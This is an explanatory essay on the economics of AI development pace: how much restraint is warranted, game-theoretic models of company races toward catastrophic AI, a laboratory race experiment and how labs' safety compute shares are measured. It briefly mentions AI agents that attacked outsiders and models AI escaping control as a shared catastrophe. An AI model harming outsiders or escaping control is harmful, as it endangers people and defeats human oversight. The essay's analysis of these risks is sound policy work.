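In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their core claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene between the two. They extend this claim to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" even then.

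But a developer that uses its newest model to build the next one is already deploying it, before any customer can refuse it. Amodei says this kind of use has been the main reason for AI's faster progress since about the summer of 2026. Holding a model back from sale does not solve this problem, and can lengthen the time in which only the developer uses it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's blog, says Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. That may have protected the public from misuse, but it also left most customers unable to judge the model for four months.

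Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a developer is its own most demanding customer. An agent that quietly ruins an experiment wastes expensive computing time, and one that leaks the model helps a rival. This is a good reason to expect reliability and security inside the company, but a weaker reason to expect protection for outsiders, such as those OpenAI's agents attacked. The usual outside checks are also missing, because a company that uses its own model doesn't have to sell it and may not need a licence. According to Zvi, Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its own safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal use.

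Anthropic has since set itself a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule exempts research on safety, security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Tech Trenches objects that the company alone decides which research is exempt.

Employees can see some of the conduct inside a company that customers can't, so good conduct there might help the company recruit even if it doesn't increase sales. But candidates have to choose an employer before they can see that conduct for themselves. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who would give candidates and customers evidence beyond the company's own claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators. According to Zvi, AI companies have admitted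 some but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

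## How much restraint would be right

Competition may push AI companies to hold back too little, and demanding customers may push some of them towards more restraint, but neither shows how much restraint would be best. Anyone who says that safety lags behind capability is assuming a standard, such as a delay that does more good than harm or a risk that nobody should take. Economists and philosophers have proposed standards ranging from launching powerful AI at once to never launching it.

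### Lives lost to delay

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI kills people. He thinks AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He calls it "a form of murder" to block AI that would have prevented such deaths (quoted in TechRadar, *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*).

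A reply in Fortune (2023) questions whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in medicine, and asks how Andreessen accounts for the lives that AI could end. The point about medicine is weaker than it looks, because a company that delays a general model for safety may be withholding it from drug developers who would have used it. The point about lives AI could end is stronger, because without an estimate of that risk nobody can tell whether delay would cause more deaths than it prevents.

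The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to do this sum. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die before long without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure disease and ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if everyone's death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

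(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

However, this compares launching now with never launching, and many advocates of restraint want to launch later. Bostrom also considers the case where safety research lowers the risk over time. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about one person in 40 dies during that year, and each would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so these deaths lower the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points as well. The best delay in this case is only eight months. It would be 2.6 years if safety research halved the risk every year, and zero if research cut it by 1% a year.

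Even Bostrom's case for speed leaves room for restraint. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the actual system. His results also depend on counting only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, which he leaves for later work.

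Bostrom says that, other things equal, the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the position in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" and says he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Faster growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value. A second car usually improves someone's life less than the first did, and a tenth car hardly improves it at all. Economists measure this rate with a number, γ, which is higher when extra consumption loses value faster.

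Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. If *c* is consumption, with today's level set to 1, the value of a year of life is then

- 6 + ln *c* when γ = 1
- 7 − 1/*c* when γ = 2

With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year, without limit. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises that value from 6 to 6.5, and even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.

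Suppose that adopting advanced AI kills everyone immediately with probability δ, and otherwise raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − δ) times the total value of the future with AI exceeds the total value without it. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, and half of that accounts for people's 1% chance of dying each year.

When γ = 2, the value of the future is the discounted total of a constant 7 a year, minus the discounted total of the 1/*c* terms, which shrink as consumption grows. At a discount rate of 2%, the constant is worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. The 1/*c* terms total 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10), or about 8.3, with it. The future is therefore worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

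Jones reports the following limits for different assumptions:

| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption barely raises the limit, because it raises the value of the future to only 350. Halving the death rate raises it to 458, because people would live 200 years on average instead of 100, and in this model extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Bostrom's limit is also so high because of longer lives, so someone who doubts that AI would greatly extend life should accept far less risk than the highest figures in either paper.

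Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit. Jones tries a much lower discount rate for the case of infinite consumption and γ = 2. If lives don't get longer, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, the limit rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the longer lives of future people also count for more.

Jones also considers a case in which the danger builds up with use, because each year of AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. With γ = 1, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is best not to start, whichever value of γ is used. Jones describes these annual risks as "completely made up". Because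 the best time to stop depends so much on the annual risk, which nobody knows, a government can't use these results to decide when to stop.

Neither version of the model includes safety research. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall, and that his limits apply once it can't.

### What share of income to spend on safety

In a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it safer. If *s* is the share they spend, the best share satisfies

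*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

The left side is safety spending relative to consumption. On the right side, η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk of extinction is δ, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, which makes *V* about 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so spending should be about 1.8% of income.

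Jones's main estimate is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes a 1% risk over the decade and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Effectiveness is then about 0.28, nearly 30 times the cautious guess, which explains most of the difference from 1.8%. The estimate falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people place a modest value on future generations.

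Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In another third, it was zero, mainly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

The 15.8% figure, from a draft of March 2025, seems inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending that share of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, at today's GDP of $85,000 per person. It would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure income per decade but the value of life in years of consumption, which overstates the value of safety tenfold. With both in the same units, spending 15.8% would be optimal if the risk were 10%, but at a risk of 1% the optimal spending on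 Jones's main assumptions would be zero. The simulations seem to have the same problem.

Jones's simpler argument still holds. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending up to about 6% of GDP a year, provided the spending removed the whole risk. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Most of that cost was forgone economic activity, so in principle the 6% could include output lost by delaying AI as well as the salaries of safety researchers.

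None of this requires anyone to value future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes. They add that an argument based on all future people would justify extreme sacrifices by those alive today, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on such an argument.

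### Waiting to learn

People may also want to go slowly because they expect to know more later. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of $10 billion a year but has a 20% chance of causing $100 billion of permanent damage, and researchers will find out within a year whether it is harmful. Waiting a year costs $10 billion in lost benefits and avoids $20 billion of damage on average. If people could later repair all but $20 billion of the damage, waiting would avoid only $4 billion on average, and it would be better to start at once.

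In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model the adoption of a risky new technology in an economy with many sectors. Society learns about the risks over time, and it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Jones summarises their finding as a case for delay when the harms of adoption are somewhat irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly.

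Firms that don't pay for all the damage they cause won't follow the best path on their own. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes a model in which the best results could come from combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) reaches a similar view without a model, arguing that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain.

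The argument for waiting is weaker if people can discover the harms only by using the technology. In that case, gradual adoption is better than none, because a few early users can reveal a problem before everyone has the technology. But slower adoption across the economy wouldn't stop a developer from using its newest model internally.

### Why the answers differ

People who accept all of this reasoning can still disagree about the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ = 2, both figures exceed the 4.9% that faster growth alone would justify but are well below the 29% that would be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would see little reason to wait in either case.

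They also disagree about how much would be lost by a delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is an upper limit on the lives lost, since even a successful superintelligence would not prevent every death from its first day. Existing models would also stay useful during a pause in training. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagines people continuing to refine them, and says he has not seen a great analysis of how much benefit each month of delay would lose.

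The right amount of restraint also depends on whether safety research is short of money or time. If it mainly needs money, a company can hire more researchers and still release its models on schedule. If researchers must run experiments one after another, or study systems that don't exist yet, extra money may achieve little and only restraint would help.

Extra time helps only if researchers use it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a regulator who promises to keep the risk of losing control of AI to about 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year. Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in whose example the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the final 18 months of development go at full speed. The regulator can keep the first promise only if safety research halves the danger nearly six times.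 This takes about 17 of the 30 months available if a company devotes all its computing power to the research. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises.

Gan proposes that the company do safety research first and develop its models later. Computing power doubles every six months in his scenario, so a company that delays development by a year can then develop its models at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises under this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from AI services over five years.

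These figures are based on forecasters' judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. He also distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of running existing ones. If the company paused development and used all its computing power to serve customers, it would postpone the first danger and prolong the second, without making the next model any safer.

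## What economic models of AI races predict

Without a regulator to order a delay, each AI company sets its own pace, and its best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists study such situations with game theory, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where nobody could do better by changing only their own. In some models of AI development the only equilibrium is a race, while in others self-interested companies hold back.

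### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its speed is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

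A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for hostility. When *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and *e* is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its speed is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The other team can then choose a safety level just under 0.3 and win. It will, because the leader's victory is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety level at or below its lead of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

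Now suppose *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the other team would have to drop below 0.2 to overtake it. Winning at that level is worth 0.2 to the other team, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 60%. In general, the leader's safety level can be as high as its lead divided by *e*. If *e* were 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution.

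More teams can make the race more dangerous. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, which happens less often in a larger field. The danger is smaller when μ is higher, meaning that differences in capability matter more relative to risk-taking. If μ were 5 and *e* were still 1, even five teams would take every precaution.

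Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. In the two-team case with μ and *e* equal to 1, teams that know neither team's capability both choose a safety level of 0.5. When they know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability. That lead averages only a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. In three-quarters of such races the lead is under 0.5, and the winner chooses a lower safety level than it would have without the information.

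Each team in this model chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. Only the winner's AI is dangerous, and teams have no way to agree on a slower race.

### The prize and the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure why companies race. He models three companies as AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three.

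The companies also compete for a commercial prize. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% if all three are level. This is the slope Dafoe described, which is how much a little more effort raises a company's chance of winning.

Gan asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a company accepted it. Delay costs the company 0.25% of its expected value because the profits come later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. But one company's delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. So the company slows down only if a month's delay by everyone would remove three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. With *N* companies, the hurdle is

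*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

The monthly discount rate, *r*, is 0.25%. κ is the strength of the contest, 0.075, which means that a month's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. π is the prize's share of everything the companies could gain, which Gan assumes is half. If the three companies made a single decision together, they would accept any delay that removed at least 0.25% a month. The hurdle of 8.3% therefore has these parts:

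- **Discounting:** 0.25%
- **Hazard imposed on the other companies:** 0.50%
- **Contest for the prize:** 7.5%

The danger percentages here are cumulative hazards, which add up month by month and can exceed 100%. A cumulative hazard of 139% corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Incentives | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
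| Full race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each company counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| One rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row shows the pace that would maximise the companies' combined value, without counting effects on anyone else. At that pace, they would nearly stop capability research for several years. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, it could cut the chance of catastrophe to 47% at best.

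Gan puts the contest's average contribution at 65% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Ending the contest alone takes the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of that improvement. But if the companies first had to count all the danger they create, ending the contest would then contribute only 39%, because each incentive magnifies the other.

Gan also didn't measure the strength of the contest. He assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The contest's 7.5% is therefore the part of the hurdle that discounting and shared danger don't explain, and it depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. If a full-speed race carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the hurdle would be 1.7%, and the contest would account for only about 1 point of it. If the chance were below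 about 12%, discounting and shared danger alone would lead the companies to spend more than half their computing power on capability research. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are lower than that, although Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates.

### More companies, or one that holds back

Extra competitors also raise the hurdle in Gan's model, from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that an extra company doesn't change the industry's total danger if everyone keeps the same pace. If each company instead adds its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

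*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption about resources. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at every kind of mental work.) Gan's model gives each new company its own computing power, while this paper divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies. According to Gan, the paper finds that dividing the pool among more companies shifts resources towards speed. The finding matters for competition policy because breaking up a large AI company adds competitors without adding any chips.

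In Gan's model, when one company holds back alone, its rivals slow down too rather than speeding up to fill the gap. If one company cuts capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three companies. When the prize is small compared with the rest of a company's value, however, rivals speed up in response to slight restraint by one company.

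Gan finds that open publication would achieve as much as a common rule. If every company published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would affect the danger and the arrival date for everyone equally, so the companies would choose the same slow pace separately as they would together. But this requires complete and immediate publication. A company that published six months late would keep a six-month lead, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

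The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. It could still reduce the danger. If audits led companies to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, since extra safety makes speed less risky. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, so these figures show only what more safety research could achieve if the Accord produced it.

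### When a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter

One might expect companies to stop racing if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Whether they would depends on what each expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
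| You race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, yet both sides would be better off if neither raced. Now suppose that racing by either side creates a danger that costs both of them 2 points:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | −2 |
| You race | 2 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, you now do better by holding back too. But if the rival races, racing still beats holding back by 2 points. In that case, the danger lowers your payoff by the same amount whether you race or hold back, so it doesn't affect your choice. This would be true even if the danger took 2,000 points from each side.

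Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds his model around this effect. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the winner takes nearly everything. If the AI escapes control, both are ruined, whoever deployed it. Waiting therefore doesn't protect a player from the other's mistake, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because deploying becomes less valuable but no less attractive relative to coming second. He also expects smaller disasters to have little effect on the race, since the prize for winning would remain.

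Tan contrasts his result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. In their model, players decide whether to start a race. In Tan's, they are already racing, and each assumes the other will continue. These two situations correspond to the two columns of the second table, so the models don't contradict each other.

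This makes beliefs about rivals very important. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible. They add that when a country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too, while an offer of cooperation may make that less likely. They are writing about rival states, but the same reasoning applies to companies, where an executive who wrongly insists that rivals will never slow down may make them less likely to do so.

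### When rivals can sustain pacing

In the second table, each side chooses once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which Gan cites, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety improves at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can strike only while at least one firm's AI is ahead of safety, but it can then come at any time, and it ends both firms' profits.

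A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. The possible equilibria are then:

| Danger of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra growth both firms get by racing instead of keeping to the pace of safety. If the danger is smaller than that, the firms prefer to race even as a pair. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival carries on. If the danger is larger than that, a firm is better off slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

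In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is a half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger, at 0.9, lies between them. If two equal firms both pace, each earns 0.40 for every unit of its initial rate of profit, compared with about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep a self-interested firm racing, even though both firms would gain about 16% by pacing together.

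The firms can sustain pacing with a threat. Both keep to the pace of safety, and if one goes faster, the other races from then on. This works without a regulator or a binding contract. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. However, if the danger grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety, firms can still get stuck racing even when safety advances almost as fast as AI does.

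Secrecy weakens the threat. If a firm's internal models become visible to its rival only after a delay, the firm can cheat by racing until the rival notices, and the rival can't close the gap by then racing too. If the danger in the example stays constant at 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety, a firm earns 0.40 from pacing, 0.345 from cheating if its rival notices at once, and 0.417 from cheating if its rival never notices. So in the middle range of danger, pacing can survive only up to a certain delay, beyond which racing is the only outcome. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, who could reveal internal progress before a model's release.

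The model's main weakness is its assumption that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, so they can wait for it to improve but can't invest in improving it. This assumption is reasonable if most safety progress comes from universities and public institutions, but less so if it comes from the firms' own safety teams.

### When firms buy safety

In Tsoy's supply chain, competition pushes the product firms to invest more in safety. For example, travel agencies might use chatbots that give customers bad legal advice. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from the others. Each agency ignores its rivals' losses, just as Gan's companies ignore the prize they take from one another. This leads to too much speed in Gan's model, because a company wins by being first, and to extra safety in Tsoy's, because a company wins by making fewer costly mistakes.

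The agencies as a group would be willing to pay the provider of the underlying AI model for more safety work, but each negotiates its fee separately. If the provider captures half of the gain under subscription fees, and quadrupling its safety data only doubles the effectiveness of its safety training, it would do a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. This assumes that the agencies also do some safety training of their own.

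Competition can also reduce safety investment in this model, because it leaves the agencies with less profit to invest. A minimum safety standard never lowers total safety investment, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to give up on AI.

However, Tsoy excludes catastrophes and assumes that safety training doesn't make the product less useful.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask whether governments could use prices to make developers of dangerous AI more careful. In their model, developers divide spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps them win. When the developers are alike, making computing power more expensive improves safety only if performance responds to extra spending more strongly than safety does. Otherwise, a tax on chips would make a disaster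 more likely.

Subsidies can also make things worse. This often happens when a government supports a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals. Supporting a much more cautious developer usually helps, but a government might find it hard to tell the two apart. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk of disaster as small as the government likes, presumably because a developer that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

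### People in a laboratory race

All of these models assume that people work out their best choice and make it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in practice. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each person played a company racing against one other company, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

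| Choice | Steps forward | Payment if rival is safe | Payment if rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on it had a 20% chance of ending. The player in front then won a prize of 100, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

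Even when the maximum risk was 90%, a player could gain a lot by choosing unsafe development once. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 59 each. If one of them is unsafe in a single round, she finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. This brings her total to 110.4, with a 10% chance of losing it all, so she can expect about 99 on average. If both players are unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7.

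Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was only 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. They added the 10% group later, and its members chose unsafe development more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the statistics and discussion support this one.)

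The clearest pattern was that people's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high when their opponent had just done so. This fits the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where one firm's racing provokes the other's. Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies and found that, at a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the opponent.

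The evidence for the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development next, but the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out people's first choices (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern seemed to reverse, with those in front more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

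Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show whether people would have acted more safely without one. The danger also fell only on the player who created it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm many others. Participants played online for small payments and had no board, investors or safety team to answer to.

### Assumptions that change the result

Companies race harder when the winner takes more. If being first mattered half as much in Gan's model, the companies would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would use all the computing power not reserved for safety, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81%. Tan suggests that companies could promise in advance to share the prize. A company that expects a large enough share of a rival's winnings has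 little reason to deploy early. Customers who switch to whichever model is best that month may have a similar effect, because an early lead is worth less if it doesn't last.

Who pays for the harm also matters. In Tan's model, the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision because each player's loss is the same whoever causes it. Liability that falls only on the player who deployed the AI would change that, and Tan calculates that a liability equal to the two players' combined losses would be enough. No court could collect it after an extinction, but Tan argues that the liability could still deter developers because they can't know beforehand whether a failure would be small or total. Fear of paying for a small failure would therefore also discourage a deployment that might cause a total one. This works only if small failures are likely enough, and the penalties large enough, to outweigh the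 prize.

Being able to observe rivals has opposite effects in different models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their precautions once, and a team that finds it has only a small lead takes fewer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what their rivals are doing and can respond, which makes cheating less profitable. So an embedded evaluator who confirms that a company is keeping to an agreed pace could help sustain the agreement. Without an agreement, news that a rival is only weeks behind might make the race worse.

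The results also depend on how much safety precautions slow a company down. If precautions slowed the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* only half as much, a team with a lead of 0.2 under complete hostility could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. If precautions didn't slow teams at all, the leader could take every precaution and still win. Research that makes safety cheaper or quicker can therefore reduce the danger even if companies remain just as hostile and keep racing. But in Gan's model, companies respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

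## How much goes to safety and how much to capability

Gan's model assumes that racing companies devote 5% of their computing power to safety research. Real figures are scarce, and the few that exist are percentages of different things.

### What Anthropic's 6% measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in a sample week went to safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates that week to 13–20 July. The 6% is a share of research computing, which excludes the chips that answer customers' requests.

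News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that it was safety's share of the research carried out by AI, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the same account. According to EconoTimes, it was the share of research computing that went to AI-driven research on any topic. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6–12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", which makes the total sound larger and the safety work narrower. Soni's version is probably right, since Ghaffary also treats both 6% and 12% as safety shares.

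Anthropic calls its estimates conservative because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. A lot of work is of this kind. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which also made chatbots much more useful. Suppose 6% of a company's research computing goes mainly to safety, 10% helps both equally, and the rest goes mainly to capability. The company could report a safety share of 6%, 11% or 16%, depending on whether it counts none, half or all of the mixed work as safety.

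The share could also be lower than 6% under a stricter rule. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish how they use their chips, and would count anything that improves capability at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They give this invented example of a disclosure:

| Use | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|
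| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Research that doesn't improve capability | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all research that doesn't improve capability is safety research, safety gets 4% of this company's computing power but 5.9% of its research computing. Adding the checks for misuse brings safety to 8% of its total computing power, and a journalist could truthfully report any of these three numbers.

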